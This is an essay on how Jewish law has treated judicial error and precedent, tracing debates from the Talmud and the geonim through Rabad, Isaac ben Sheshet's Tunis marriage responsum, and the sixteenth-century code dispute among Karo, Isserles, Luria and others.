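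Rava's student Rav Pappa defined an error in weighing opinions as ruling against general practice in a dispute where nobody has declared that the law follows either sage. The manuscripts, and the texts that Alfasi, Rashi and Maimonides used, have an Aramaic phrase meaning "the practice of the world", which Rashi took to mean what most judges do. The printed Talmud has a similar phrase meaning "the course of the Talmudic discussion". On the printed reading, a judge could find his mistake by studying the text more carefully, but on the older reading he has to know how his colleagues rule. Shapira considers the printed reading secondary.

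On the older reading, the Talmud itself gives precedent a limited role. Nissim of Gerona says that when sages disagree and judges have no settled practice, a judge who follows either side has acted validly. Menahem ha-Meiri likewise holds that such a judge has made no error unless there is clear proof against him. Shapira infers that the situation Rav Pappa describes was fairly rare.

Settled law includes more than the Mishnah. Rav Hamnuna asked Rav Sheshet whether a judge who contradicted the teachings of Rabbi Hiyya and Rabbi Oshaya, which were not in the Mishnah, had also erred in settled law. Rav Sheshet said he had. He gave the same answer about Rav and Samuel, who belonged to the first generation after the Mishnah. When Rav Hamnuna finally asked about "mine and yours," Rav Sheshet replied, "Are we reed cutters?", meaning that they were scholars too and their rulings counted.

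A defender of later authorities could rely heavily on this conversation. Rav Sheshet counts the rulings of living scholars as settled law, so the category must have grown with each generation, and he gives no date after which it should stop. Anyone who wants to exclude the geonim has to find a cut-off outside this passage. Maimonides used the people's acceptance of the completed Talmud.

The Palestinian Talmud preserves a more lenient view of settled law. A man had died while other people held some of his property, and a local court awarded it to his widow, who was poor, to cover her marriage settlement. The court apparently relied on Rabbi Tarfon, who favoured the weakest claimant, although the law followed Rabbi Akiva, who favoured the heirs. Resh Lakish sent the patriarch's servants to take the property back, and Rabbi Yohanan told him he had acted wrongly. Rabbi Jeremiah explained that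 both men thought the verdict mistaken but disagreed about whether a mistake in rabbinic law, as opposed to biblical law, was serious enough to undo it. Shapira suggests that Rabbi Yohanan let judges depart from a rabbinic rule when the circumstances called for it. If so, the Babylonian sages chose the stricter view, since in their discussion an error in settled law always voids the verdict.

Neither Talmud provides a regular court of appeal to determine when a judge has erred. Rabbi Tarfon learned of his error indirectly. He had declared a cow unfit to eat because its womb was missing, and fed it to the dogs. Other sages then permitted eating such an animal, and a physician named Todos reported that no cow or sow left Alexandria until her womb had been cut out. "There goes your donkey, Tarfon," he said to himself, expecting to have to pay for the cow. Rabbi Akiva reassured him that a recognised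 expert was exempt from paying. Shapira points out that the sages must have been ruling on a different cow, because the dogs had eaten the first one. So Tarfon accepted that he had been wrong because a more authoritative body had decided a similar case the other way.

### Rabad and the rulings of the geonim

A judge may contradict settled law because he does not know it or because he disagrees with it. Hanina Ben-Menahem, a scholar of Jewish law, argued that the Talmud's concept of error covers only ignorance, so a judge who knowingly departs from settled law has not erred. Shapira disputes this. The Mishnah describes the error by its result, which is that the wrong party pays, and Resh Lakish reversed the widow's judges without asking whether they knew the rule. If Shapira is right, the only way to protect a knowing departure is to show that the rule was not settled law.

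Rabad and Zerahiah ha-Levi disagreed over whether later scholars could depart from the rulings of the geonim. In the passage that Washofsky translates, Rabad writes that we do not "have the authority to dispute the ruling of a gaon" on the strength of our own opinion, and that we may not reinterpret a text to reach a different decision. He makes an exception only for a well-known controversy.

The doctrine would have little force without the ban on reinterpretation, because a judge who disagrees with a gaon almost always says that he is following the Talmud and that the gaon misread it. Maimonides and Asher both thought this a good defence, but Rabad does not allow it. Under his doctrine, if a judge knowingly awards the disputed house to the buyer against a gaon's responsum, the verdict is void, just as if he had contradicted a Mishnah, however good his proofs are.

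Rabad's own career is hard to reconcile with this doctrine, since he made his name by departing from the geonim's readings of the Talmud. The historian Haym Soloveitchik proposed that the remark describes scholars' practice rather than forbidding dissent, since rejecting a geonic doctrine was virtually unheard of. Washofsky doesn't think this resolves the conflict. He tentatively suggests that Rabad was writing a book against Zerahiah, whom he disliked, and attacked him wherever he looked vulnerable, even with arguments Rabad would not have accepted himself.

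There is also some disagreement about what Rabad held. Shapira says in a footnote that Rabad, like Asher, treated a judge's ignorance of the geonim as an error but not his considered disagreement with them. This is hard to reconcile with the passage Washofsky translates, which concerns a judge who knows the gaon's ruling well enough to dispute it. The strict doctrine is therefore best read as a position Rabad stated in the heat of an argument. It is coherent and others could adopt it, but his own example does not support it.

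The passage does not explain why a gaon's reading should outweigh a later scholar's, but one possible reason is the geonim's role in the Talmud's history. Posen Library's *The Geonim of Babylonia and the Rabbinic Legacy* credits their literary work with making the Babylonian tradition authoritative across the Jewish world, where there is little sign that it had previously been well known or uniformly observed. A medieval judge who cited the Talmud against the geonim was therefore relying on a book that he owed largely to them. This is a reason to expect that they understood it well, but it does not make their every ruling binding, because people who preserve a text and persuade others to accept it can still misread a particular line.

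### Ibn Migash and the risk of trusting oneself

Joseph ibn Migash of Seville (d. 1141) is associated with a more practical argument. According to Leibowitz (2014), he left home at twelve to study with Alfasi in Lucena, later succeeded him, and headed the academy there for thirty-eight years. Maimonides wrote that Ibn Migash's intellect frightened anyone who studied his words.

Spanish scholars had already quarrelled about the geonim. In the eleventh century, the circle around Samuel ha-Nagid, a statesman and Talmudist, tried to play down the expertise of the geonim, especially Hayya. A poet whom Samuel supported praised him by saying that Hayya was nothing compared with him. The Seforim Blog's *Review of Ha-Sefer ha-Kollel (Kitāb al-Ḥāwī) by Rabbi David ben Saʿadya al-Ger* suggests that when Alfasi attacked one scholar for disagreeing with Hayya, he may have been hinting that a whole generation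 had exposed its shortcomings by straying too far from the geonim. Ibn Migash may have learned some of his caution from Alfasi, his teacher.

Later writers cite ibn Migash's responsum 114 for the view that ruling from the geonim's responsa is safer than trusting one's own reading of the Talmud. This argument assumes only that a typical judge makes more mistakes when he works out the law himself than when he copies an answer from someone who understood it. It holds even if the geonim had no formal authority and were sometimes wrong.

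It seems plausible that many judges would make fewer mistakes by relying on a responsum than by interpreting the Talmud themselves. The Talmud records long debates, often without saying who won, and a reader who misses a later passage may take a rejected opinion for the law. He will not notice, because a misreading feels the same as a correct reading. A judge who relies on a responsum can still err by applying it to a case that differs from the original in an important way, but he has to get only one comparison right instead of a whole chain of interpretation.

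Asher's review of Mazli'ah's judgment is less opposed to following earlier rulings than it seems. Mazli'ah followed Maimonides' code and still went wrong, but the code left out the facts and reasons that a responsum usually includes. Asher also accepted that a judge who could not decide by proof should not act as though he could. He did want a capable judge to decide for himself, but there is an argument from risk that even a capable judge should distrust his own confidence, because incapable judges have it too. Ibn Migash's advice carries some weight because he was capable himself and so was not excusing his own weakness.

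### Why judges follow precedent even where they may depart

Washofsky's case centres on a number of great Talmudists who argued that present-day decisions should conform to those of the outstanding geonim. These scholars had the strongest claim to ignore precedent, yet they regarded following it as the right way to decide, not just as a convenience for weaker judges.

Washofsky's larger thesis is that earlier rulings restrict a decisor a great deal in practice, although in theory only the Talmud binds. He therefore warns against building a general principle out of a few famous phrases, such as Roth's formula that a judge must rule by his own best understanding and the comparison of Jephthah with Samuel. He argues that when a legal community departs from its stated theory so often, the theory may be wrong.

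Washofsky begins with the error in weighing opinions. Contradicting the Talmud is clearly a mistake, but it is less obvious why a judge should owe anyone money for disagreeing with other judges about a question the Talmud left open. Washofsky answers that litigants reasonably expect their judge to decide as most judges in their community would. A merchant who wrote his contracts under the prevailing rule has a fair complaint if a judge applies a different one without warning. The judge shares this expectation. Maimonides describes the judge who makes this error as not knowing about the universal tendency, and Washofsky takes this to imply that the judge would have followed it if he had known.

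The inference is reasonable but not conclusive. Maimonides' wording covers a judge who did not know the general practice. It does not settle the case of a judge who knew the practice, thought it mistaken, and had good proofs, and Asher would have seen no error in that judge's ruling. The argument from expectations is stronger here, because the merchant loses just as much when the dissenting judge is learned as when he is ignorant.

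Consensus restricts judges more widely. A question may stay open for generations until most decisors settle on an answer. Scholars go on studying the rejected opinions, but people come to regard the accepted answer as the law, and anyone who disputes it carries a heavy burden of proof. Washofsky's examples include communities that chose to follow a single decisor, the formal rules for choosing among authorities, and even Orthodox Judaism, which he describes as a community's agreement to follow the interpretations of a particular set of rabbis.

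This could be seen as only social pressure, since members of any group treat a person who reopens old questions as a troublemaker, even if the group's rules allow him to do it. Washofsky accepts the distinction between social pressure and rules, but replies that practice determines what law people live by, and that some writers have also defended consensus in theory. One defence is that the leading sages of each generation have special insight. Another comes from Joseph B. Soloveitchik, the foremost thinker of American Modern Orthodoxy in the twentieth century, who distinguished a tradition of learning from a tradition of practice. The tradition of learning consists of arguments about texts, and a better argument can overturn a worse one. He wrote that "reasoning and proofs cannot prevail" in the tradition of practice, which consists of the ways the Jewish people have come to perform the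 commandments.

Soloveitchik's distinction strengthens the case for precedent by explaining why a good proof may be irrelevant, which Rabad's statement did not do. If the way people keep a commandment has become part of the commandment, a scholar can show that the practice began in a misreading without changing the law. The explanation works best for things that ordinary people do regularly. It helps much less with an unusual lawsuit, or where court practice differs from what the books require.

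### A marriage in Tunis

Washofsky tests his thesis on a responsum by Isaac ben Sheshet (1326–1408), a leading authority in Spain and North Africa. He uses a responsum because its author must deal openly with rulings that conflict with his own. Washofsky says that this is only one example and that a proper study would take many volumes. The case shows how a decisor could avoid following a precedent, but it does not establish how often this happened.

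A man in Tunis named Shmuel Aramah planned to marry a ninety-year-old woman who was said to be worth eighty gold doubloons. The Jewish community's leaders objected that he wanted her money, not the marriage. They also pointed out that he had no children, so he had not fulfilled the commandment to "be fruitful and multiply." Aramah complained to the city's Muslim ruler that the Jews were stopping him from marrying, even though men in every Jewish community married women much older than themselves. The two sides agreed to ask Isaac.

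Isaac began with the controlling rule and did not try to weaken it. The Talmud, in the translation on Sefaria, says that a man without children "must marry a woman capable of bearing children," but a man with children may marry a woman who is not. Maimonides had codified the rule, with an exception for a man who has another wife with whom he can fulfil the commandment to have children. As Washofsky recounts, Isaac added that a court should prevent a forbidden match and break it up if it took place. The Talmud even provides for forcing a man to divorce a wife who has borne no children in ten years. Isaac observed that such a wife's infertility might be an illness that would pass, so the rule must apply all the more strongly to a woman who could certainly never conceive.

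Aramah had no children, no other wife is mentioned, and his bride was ninety. Isaac acknowledged that the rule covered his case, but then wrote, "Yet what can I do?" He had never seen or heard of a court in his time forcing a divorce on these grounds. Washofsky reports that Isaac had also never seen a court protest when a father married off his minor daughter, or when the daughter of a priest or a scholar married an ignorant man, although the sources disapproved of all these matches.

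Isaac thought the courts had good reasons not to enforce every rule about suitable marriages. If they did, they would have to compel a great many divorces. Most of the wives would be owed their marriage settlements and dowries, and because people fought over every settlement, the quarrels would be endless. For generations, therefore, the sages had left such couples alone unless the marriage was incestuous or forbidden to a priest, or the couple brought a dispute to court themselves.

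At this stage Isaac had a reason for the leaders of Tunis to do nothing, but the marriage was still contrary to law. Washofsky stresses that Isaac did not claim that generations of inaction by the courts had changed the law, as a strong believer in precedent might have. Nor did Isaac claim that Maimonides had misunderstood the Talmud, as a strong believer in independence might have.

Instead he cited a story from another part of the Talmud. A childless woman asked Rav Nahman to grant her a divorce so that she could marry someone else. He told her that she had no claim, because the commandment to have children applied only to men. She replied that a woman like her needed "a staff in her hand and a hoe for burial," meaning a child to support her in old age and bury her when she died. Rav Nahman agreed that in such a case the court should require the divorce.

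Isaac applied her words to the bride in Tunis. He wrote that this elderly woman might want to be known as married, and to have a husband in place of a son as her staff and her hoe. She had found a man who was willing to marry her because he was poor. Isaac wrote that the leaders could avert their eyes if they wished, as many great communities full of scholars had done.

Washofsky explains that Isaac changed the question from whether Aramah could neglect his duty to have children, which had only one possible answer, to whether an old woman could have someone to look after her. The rules about having children then no longer seemed decisive, and Aramah now looked like a poor man making the best of things rather than a fortune hunter. Washofsky compares this to one of the "leeways" that the American legal scholar Karl Llewellyn found in the work of judges, in which a judge brings in a source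 that nobody had previously thought relevant and uses it to reach a result that the usual sources would not allow.

Rav Nahman's ruling does not prove as much as Isaac needed. It allowed a woman who wanted children to leave her marriage, but Isaac applied it to a woman who could not have children and wanted to marry. Isaac's phrase "in place of a son" shows that he knew he was making a substitution. The ruling also concerned the wife's interests, and however strong those are, they do not fulfill the husband's duty. Because of her need, it might be kind to allow the marriage, but Aramah would still be childless.

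Washofsky nevertheless concludes that Isaac supplied a legal justification for the marriage and reread the law as positively approving it. This may go too far, because Isaac's final words allow the leaders to avert their eyes, and people do not usually need permission to look away from something lawful. A more modest reading is that the marriage could go ahead mainly because of the courts' long inaction, and that the story about Rav Nahman gave the leaders a reason to feel that this particular marriage deserved their indulgence. On either reading, the rule remained in force and the marriage could take place.

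### Deference or independence?

A defender of precedent would call Isaac's ruling deference. He accepted the rule, agreed that it covered the case, and even strengthened it by pointing out that old age is more final than illness. He did not claim to understand the Talmud better than Maimonides. He tolerated the marriage only with the support of both a long-standing court practice and a Talmudic story, and he told the leaders only that they could leave it alone. A childless man who asks whether he may marry a woman unable to conceive will still be told no. If Isaac had felt free to rule as he liked, most of the responsum would have been unnecessary.

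A defender of independent judgment would reply that Isaac made the most important decision himself. No earlier authority had told him that the case was about an old woman's support. He decided from the two people in front of him that the usual rule missed something important, and he found a text to support this. Washofsky himself calls the alternative precedent new law. He also writes that the scholar determines how far a precedent influences a ruling, as one practitioner among others whom he must persuade. This is close to Asher's requirement that a judge's proofs convince his contemporaries. The order of the argument also proves little about Isaac's motives. Washofsky warns that the author of a responsum may have reached his answer before he considered the arguments for it.

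Rabad would probably have agreed with the defender of independence about what Isaac did, but condemned it. His ban on reading a text differently to escape a gaon's ruling targets this kind of manoeuvre. The ruling in the Tunis case came from the Talmud and Maimonides, not a gaon, but a judge who may not reinterpret a text to escape a gaon's ruling can hardly be free to do so to escape the Talmud's. The precedent side therefore contains two different positions. Rabad wants the earlier ruling to determine the result, whereas Washofsky describes a practice in which it determines what the judge must respond to.

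In Washofsky's account, precedent does constrain judges, but some more than others. To set a precedent aside, a judge must know the sources well and find another text that his readers will accept. A learned and inventive decisor can usually do this and a mediocre one cannot, which is roughly the distinction that Asher wanted to draw openly. Rereading a precedent has one advantage over openly rejecting it. If Isaac was mistaken about the bride in Tunis, his mistake affected one marriage, whereas a judge who wrongly declares that Maimonides misread the Talmud removes the rule for everyone who relies on him. The disadvantage is that a reader who looks only at the rule will not learn how little the courts enforced it.

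Something similar happened to Isaac's own responsum. Washofsky notes that Joseph Karo cited its opening as proof that a court forces a man to divorce a wife who is past childbearing, without mentioning what Isaac then said about the courts' actual practice. Moses Isserles relied on that later part and ruled that the custom in his day was not to use force in such matters. Both men treated Isaac as an authority, but they took different rulings from the same responsum.

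## The sixteenth-century dispute over codes and printed books

Karo and Isserles, who took different rulings from Isaac ben Sheshet's responsum, were both trying to reduce a huge body of medieval argument to rules that a working rabbi could use, but they disagreed about how to choose those rules. Several other rabbis of their century thought a judge should not take his rulings from a code at all.

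### Karo's three pillars

Karo wrote the Shulchan Arukh in old age as a short companion to a much larger work, the Beit Yosef. The Beit Yosef is a commentary on the Tur, the code that Asher ben Yehiel's son Jacob wrote in the fourteenth century. Yitzhak Gilat, in a Hebrew lecture at Bar-Ilan University for the Shulchan Arukh's four-hundredth anniversary, says that Karo spent thirty-two years on the Beit Yosef.

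Sefaria's *I Don't Want Your Set Table* reproduces parts of its introduction, in which Karo complains that so many books explained the law that the Torah had become an endless number of Torahs. He says that authors repeated their predecessors or contradicted them without citing them. A decisor would state a rule as if everyone agreed with it, but a reader who looked further would find that great scholars disagreed.

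Karo's first remedy was to put the opinions side by side. According to Washofsky, the Beit Yosef draws on more than thirty works, so its owner had something like a library of Jewish law. But Karo also wanted to reach decisions, because he meant the work to establish "one Torah and one law."

He considered using proofs from the Talmud to decide between the medieval authorities, as Asher had required, but rejected the method for several reasons. The Tosafists, Nachmanides, Solomon ben Adret and Nissim of Gerona had already filled their books with proofs for every side, and it would be presumptuous to think he could add to them. His own generation could barely understand its predecessors' words, let alone improve on them. Even if it could, the method would take far too long.

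Karo asks who would dare to put his head between the mountains, meaning the great earlier authorities, and decide which of them is right. Isaiah di Trani had used the same image three centuries earlier as a reason to examine the arguments. Karo had many more arguments to examine, and he thought their number made a confident answer less likely. Washofsky reads him as accepting that a judge has discretion in theory but denying that many judges can use it in practice.

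Karo ruled by counting the opinions of Alfasi, Maimonides and Asher, whom he called the three pillars on whom the Jewish people relied for their rulings. Where two of them agreed, he followed the two, unless all or most other scholars rejected that view and the contrary practice had spread. Where none of the three had addressed a question, he followed the well-known scholars who had. He also told communities that customarily forbade something to keep forbidding it even if his count permitted it, because they had accepted the word of the sage who forbade it.

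Suppose that, in the case of the lender and the guarantor from the discussion of Asher, Alfasi and Maimonides think this form of guarantee valid, Asher thinks it invalid, and the Tosafists have strong proofs for Asher's view. Karo sets out all these views in the Beit Yosef, then checks whether most scholars and the prevailing practice are against Alfasi and Maimonides. If not, he rules the guarantee valid and the guarantor pays, however good the Tosafists' proofs are.

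In this example, Karo's count goes against Asher's view on guarantees and also replaces his rule for a judge who can't decide by proof. Asher would have had that judge leave the money with the guarantor. Under Karo's method, the judge need not be in doubt, because he can always count the authorities on each side.

Gilat explains that counting opinions is legally difficult because the Torah's rule of following the majority applies to judges who sit together, hear each other out and vote. Later authorities held that the rule does not apply to scholars who never discussed the question together, and still less to scholars of different generations whose opinions survive only in books. Alfasi, Maimonides and Asher never sat on a court together, and although Asher knew what the other two had written, they could not answer him.

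Karo could reply that he was not claiming to have convened a court. He said he chose these three because Jews already relied on them, an argument from acceptance like the one Maimonides gave for the Talmud. But Maimonides used that argument to deny that anyone after the Talmud binds all Israel, and Asher taught judges to depart from a gaon when they had the proofs. Maimonides and Asher, two of Karo's three pillars, would therefore have objected to being used this way.

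### Isserles and the most recent authorities

*The Codification of Jewish Law on the Cusp of Modernity* says that Moses Isserles of Kraków responded to both of Karo's works. He answered the Beit Yosef with his own commentary, the Darkhei Moshe, and the Shulchan Arukh with glosses.

In the introduction to the Darkhei Moshe, Isserles complains that Karo was by nature drawn to great names, and that he ruled on the word of two or three authorities and ignored the other masters of the law. Isserles also objects that these authorities were too early. He points out that Alfasi, the oldest of Karo's three main authorities, had himself ruled that the law follows the latest scholars, and that many others agreed. A judge who relies on Alfasi should presumably accept this ruling too.

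The rule that the law follows the latest authorities (*hilkheta ke-vatra'ei* in Aramaic) began, according to Washofsky, as a geonic rule of thumb for disputes among the Talmud's own sages. Medieval rabbis extended it to disputes among their predecessors, and modern scholars disagree about whom they counted as the latest. If the living judge is one of the latest authorities, he should follow his own judgment under the rule, with the same freedom that Maimonides and Asher gave him. If the latest authorities are a known group of fairly recent rabbis and books, he must follow them.

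Washofsky has little doubt that Isserles meant the second. For Isserles, the latest authorities were the recent ones whose written decisions his communities customarily followed, not his own generation. He and Karo therefore agreed that some precedents bind but disagreed about which ones. Both still left room for a rabbi's own judgment, particularly on questions nobody had decided before.

If the recent German and Polish authorities had sided with Asher on guarantees, the guarantor in Kraków would keep his money and the one in Karo's town of Safed would pay. Isserles could accept this difference more easily than Karo. Gilat quotes him as complaining that Karo had written the Shulchan Arukh as though God had given its rulings to Moses, and that the rulings would overturn the customs of whole countries. Asher had made nearly the same complaint about Maimonides.

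The preference for later authorities needs a justification, since most rabbis thought that the generations were in decline. Mordechai Gudman (2021), in a Hebrew article on the rule, lists several: methods of study had changed, the latest generation had a wisdom of its own, and later authorities had seen what the earlier ones wrote. The last is Asher's old argument, and it applies only if the later authority had seen the earlier opinion. If he had not, his ruling gives no reason to think that the earlier one was wrong.

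### Luria and the living objector

Solomon Luria, who headed the academy at Lublin, rejected both methods. Abraham reports his view that there has been no accepted rule for following any one gaon or later scholar since the days of Ravina and Rav Ashi, the last sages of the Talmud, and that only proof from the Talmud decides a question. Luria was ready to disagree with Maimonides, Rabad and a major French code after examining a question himself.

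Luria did set a limit, holding that nobody has the authority to resolve a question that the Talmud marks as unresolved with the word *teiku*. But where two sages disagree and the Talmud leaves the dispute undecided without that word, he allowed a later scholar to bring a proof and decide between them. Abraham argues that the great majority of Talmudic disputes are of this second kind, which would leave Luria's judge a great deal to decide.

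His reasons were partly mystical. Lamm and Kirschenbaum cite his introduction to the tractate Bava Kamma, where he says that all souls were present at Sinai and that each received the revelation through its own channel and according to its own capacity. People can therefore reach incompatible opinions that are all true. For someone who believes this, Karo's endless number of Torahs is less alarming, and it is harder to justify letting a vote among three scholars replace what a fourth has understood for himself.

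In his introduction to the tractate Hullin, partly translated on Sefaria, Luria admits that Karo was so thorough in the Beit Yosef that he left hardly any room for others. But he accuses Karo of inventing compromises from his gut, often against received tradition in ritual matters. Students, he says, follow these rulings without realising that Karo has decided against the Tosafists and against authorities whom their own communities follow. They believe whatever is written in the book, and ignore a living man who screams that the law is otherwise and brings complete proofs.

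Luria blamed this on the state of the rabbinate, which he thought had many ordained rabbis but few who really studied. A comprehensive book made the two hard to tell apart, since a beginner could look up the same answer as a master. Ibn Migash had wanted weak judges to rely on earlier responsa, but Luria worried that once they had a book to rely on, they would stop listening to anyone who could correct them.

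Luria doesn't consistently argue for independence. He also criticises Karo for departing from tradition, and the screaming man in his example may have either a proof or a tradition. Gilat notes that Luria cites a responsum in which Asher reports that the Tosafists Jacob Tam and Isaac of Dampierre were greater than Maimonides. Rank shouldn't matter to someone who accepts only proofs, so the citation makes more sense as a reply to Karo on Karo's own terms. If great names decide the law, Luria can ask why the French ones don't count, and he can quote Asher, the third of Karo's own pillars, in their favour.

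Gilat adds that Polish scholars felt this so strongly partly because Karo's three pillars left out the Tosafists. Polish academies taught the Tosafists' methods of analysis, and students there were used to treating the Tosafists as a source of law almost like the Mishnah and the Talmud.

### Hayyim ben Bezalel's stolen notes

Before he glossed Karo's code, Isserles wrote one of his own, the *Torat Hatat*, on forbidden and permitted food. Hayyim ben Bezalel, a German rabbi, attacked it in *Vikuach Mayim Hayyim*, which was printed in 1712, long after both men had died.

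Hayyim compares legal rulings with cooking. A man enjoys food he has prepared to his own taste and does not want to wait at another man's table. Nor does he enjoy another's ruling unless his own mind agrees with it, and he especially does not want to depend on recent authors and their "set table" (the literal meaning of Shulchan Arukh). Hayyim says this is why earlier scholars refrained from writing special books on what is forbidden and permitted, since such books would fix law and custom for the public. He is astonished that Isserles ignored all this.

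Hayyim then uses Isserles's defence of Polish custom against him. Isserles had insisted on recording where his country's customs differed from those of the East, so that Karo's rulings would not displace them. Hayyim says somebody must now do the same for Germany, whose Jews had even less reason to give up their customs for those of Poland. He says the German Jews had inherited their Torah from the time of the Temple's destruction.

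Isserles would have found this hard to answer on principle, because he had made the same argument earlier in the dispute. But Hayyim's position also has a difficulty, because it leads back to the situation Karo was trying to end. If Germany may refuse Poland's book, a single German town may refuse a book about Germany, and by the cooking comparison one rabbi may refuse his neighbour's. Hayyim seems not to have minded this. Gilat cites his description of how a judge worked before the codes, studying the Talmud and the early decisors and choosing the view that seemed most reasonable to him. Hayyim thought judges should still work this way, even though it took a long time, which was Karo's reason for avoiding it.

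Hayyim did not object to notes. He says he collected rulings himself for about sixteen years and put them in order because the pressures of the time made him forgetful. Students lodging in his house stole the collection and secretly copied it. When he found out, he took the copy back in a rage, because he had written the collection only for himself and did not want anyone else to rely on it. Other people would have seen his answers without the study that had led him to them.

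### Judah Loew on the judge who errs

Hayyim's brother was Judah Loew, the rabbi of Prague who, in later legend, made the Golem. His *Netivot Olam* (*Eternal Paths*) contains the most radical defence of independent judgment in the dispute. The Posen Library's entry on the book dates it to 1595 and describes Loew as an educational reformer who wanted students to move in stages to harder texts. He objected when they stopped before reaching the Talmud.

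In chapter 15 of the part called the Path of Torah, Judah Loew begins with a Talmudic remark that some teachers destroy the world. Rashi explains that these teachers rule from the Mishnah without the discussion that interprets it. Judah Loew says that his own generation would be lucky to have such teachers, because the Mishnah is at least the beginning of the Talmud. He says the rabbis of his day rule from collections that were made only for practical use and that nobody studies to learn the reasons behind the rulings.

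He excuses the earlier codifiers, Maimonides and Jacob ben Asher. He says they meant only to state the conclusions that follow from the Talmud, and would not have written their codes had it occurred to them that people would rule from them without knowing where the law came from. This is doubtful in the case of Maimonides, who tells readers in his introduction to study the written Torah and then his code, from which they will know the entire oral law without needing any other book in between. Maimonides may have been thinking of people who wanted to learn the law, not of judges, but he can hardly have been surprised that readers relied on his code alone.

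Judah Loew thinks it is better for a judge to rule from the Talmud, even though he may rule wrongly. He argues that a sage has only what his intellect gives him and what he understands from the Talmud. If his understanding misleads him, God still loves him, because he ruled as his reason required. Judah Loew then quotes the saying "A judge has only what his own eyes see." He adds that such a judge is better than one who rules from a book without knowing the reason for the ruling, like a blind man walking along a road.

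In Sanhedrin, the saying only excuses a careful judge who errs. Judah Loew goes further and ranks that judge above a colleague who gets the answer right. Abraham finds support for Loew in the Talmud's account of Rabbi Meir, whose colleagues did not follow his rulings because they could not fully understand his reasoning. They seem to have suspected that he was the better scholar, but they still ruled by what they could understand.

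Abraham uses the Sabbath to show how far this goes. One man reasons carefully but reaches the wrong conclusion and does forbidden work, while another keeps the Sabbath correctly, but only because a sage told him to. On Abraham's reading, Judah Loew prefers the first man, and he likens a judge who rules only because a book says so to a sorcerer who recites a formula without knowing why it works.

The example is easier to accept than a lawsuit would be, because the man who misjudges the Sabbath harms nobody else. If a judge misreads the Talmud and takes a widow's house, God's love for the judge does little to help her, and she would have been better off with a judge who copied the right answer. Judah Loew discusses the judge's standing before God but not the effect on the losing party. His comparison to a blind man also suggests a practical argument. Someone who walks by memory arrives safely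 as long as the road stays the same, but he can't tell when it has changed. Mazli'ah, whose judgment Asher overturned, had made that kind of mistake with Maimonides' code.

### The rabbi who would not write a code

Isserles's rule of following the latest authorities gives a rabbi a reason to be careful about what he publishes, because his own book may soon be the latest. According to the encyclopedia entry *Shalom Shakhna ben Joseph*, Shalom Shachna, who headed the Lublin academy before Luria, had already refused to write any halakhic work because he was reluctant to have people accept his decisions as final. The entry connects this with his dislike of dogmatism and his attention to the circumstances of his own time. He also told his son Israel not to print his manuscripts.

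The same entry describes Shachna as independent and firm in his decisions, but he feared that other judges would treat a ruling made for one set of circumstances as the law for all of them. Rava had told his students to learn nothing from his judgments after his death, but he had left the judgments available to them. Shachna went further by trying to leave few judgments behind.

Shachna was only partly successful. Some of his responsa survived and reached print. Isserles, his son-in-law, wrote of him with great respect in his own responsa and then became one of the two most influential codifiers of the age. If a great rabbi leaves no book, judges will rely on someone else's, and Shachna's refusal to write one did not slow those who were willing.

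### Isserles's gloss, clause by clause

Isserles was less rigid than his rule suggests. In his gloss at the beginning of chapter 25 of Choshen Mishpat, the section of the Shulchan Arukh on civil law, he explains when a judge may reject the decisors. An annotated English translation on Sefaria lets readers follow the sources of each part.

Karo rules that if a judge errs in something evident and known, his verdict is void and the case starts again. His examples are laws stated in the Mishnah, in the Gemara "or in the rulings of the Codifiers." The last phrase extends error in settled law to post-Talmudic books. The notes derive it from the Talmud's remark about reed cutters, which concerned the standing of living sages, not the books of dead ones. In the version the notes quote, the remark is Rav Ashi's answer to Ravina.

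The gloss then opens with "Yet some say." Isserles presents what follows as an opinion he found in the Tur in Asher's name, not as his own rule.

The opinion applies if it "appears to the Judge and to his contemporaries," on the strength of compelling proofs, that the law differs from what the decisors say. The judge's colleagues must therefore be convinced too, and a merely plausible argument is not enough. Asher set the same requirement, that a judge's proofs should persuade the scholars of his time. The notes connect the clause with Rava's instruction to his students and with Rashbam's explanation of it. Rashbam takes Rava to mean that the students should rule by whatever opinion they are inclined to accept, because everything depends on the judge's discernment. Isserles's clause is narrower because it requires proof rather than an inclination, and also requires the agreement of the judge's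 contemporaries, whom Rashbam does not mention.

Such a judge "can differ" with the decisors, "since it is not mentioned in the Gemara." He may not differ where the Talmud has settled the matter, but according to the notes he may depart even from the rulings of the geonim. Up to this point Isserles repeats Asher's position almost unchanged.

Isserles restricts it in the next clause, adding that a judge should still not be lenient where the works that have spread among most Jews are strict. He takes this from Israel Isserlein, a leading Austrian rabbi of the fifteenth century. The notes trace it further back, to a Talmudic discussion from which Nissim of Gerona derived rules about prohibitions. If a court's prohibition has spread among most of the people, no later court can cancel it, even a greater one. If it has not spread although most people could live with it, a greater court can cancel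 it. If it has not spread because most people could not live with it, even a lesser court can.

These rules concern prohibitions that a court has issued. Maimonides had distinguished a court's decrees, which later courts could not freely overturn, from its interpretations of the law, which they could. A strict opinion in a book is usually an interpretation. Isserles's restriction treats it like a decree once enough people have accepted the book, so a judge may have to forbid what the author forbade even if he has an excellent proof that the author misread the Talmud.

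Under this restriction, a judge who concludes from the Talmud that the accepted works are too lenient may say so, but one who finds them too strict may not act on it. Over time this should make the law stricter. Karo's advice about local custom also tends to do so, since it protects the customs of places that forbid something and does not mention places that permit it.

According to a note citing Joshua Falk's commentary, the restriction applies to ritual law and not to lawsuits. In a lawsuit, a judge cannot take the stricter course with both sides, because freeing the guarantor is strict with the lender. The ordinary rule there is that the claimant must prove his case. The judge in the guarantor's case may therefore reject the accepted books in favor of either side if he has compelling proofs.

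Isserles ends with an exception that lets a judge be lenient if he has a tradition from his teachers not to follow the stringency. In ritual law, a judge may therefore depart from a widely accepted book because of what his own teacher did in his own town, but not because of a proof from the Talmud. Luria had complained that students ignored a living man who told them the book was wrong. Isserles gives such a man a hearing if he speaks for a tradition, but not if he has only worked the matter out himself.

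### What printing changed

Isserles's test depends on which works have spread among most Jews, so it was much easier to apply when many people owned the same book in the same form.

Morsel-Eisenberg (2018), in *The Organization Of Halakhic Knowledge In Early Modern Europe*, describes how scholars in the German communities relied on personal compilations before print. A scholar copied the texts he needed, or had someone copy them for him, in whatever order suited him. No two collections were the same, and they left out much of the law, because students learned it by watching and asking their teachers. Hayyim's sixteen years of notes fit this practice, as does his anger when the students copied them.

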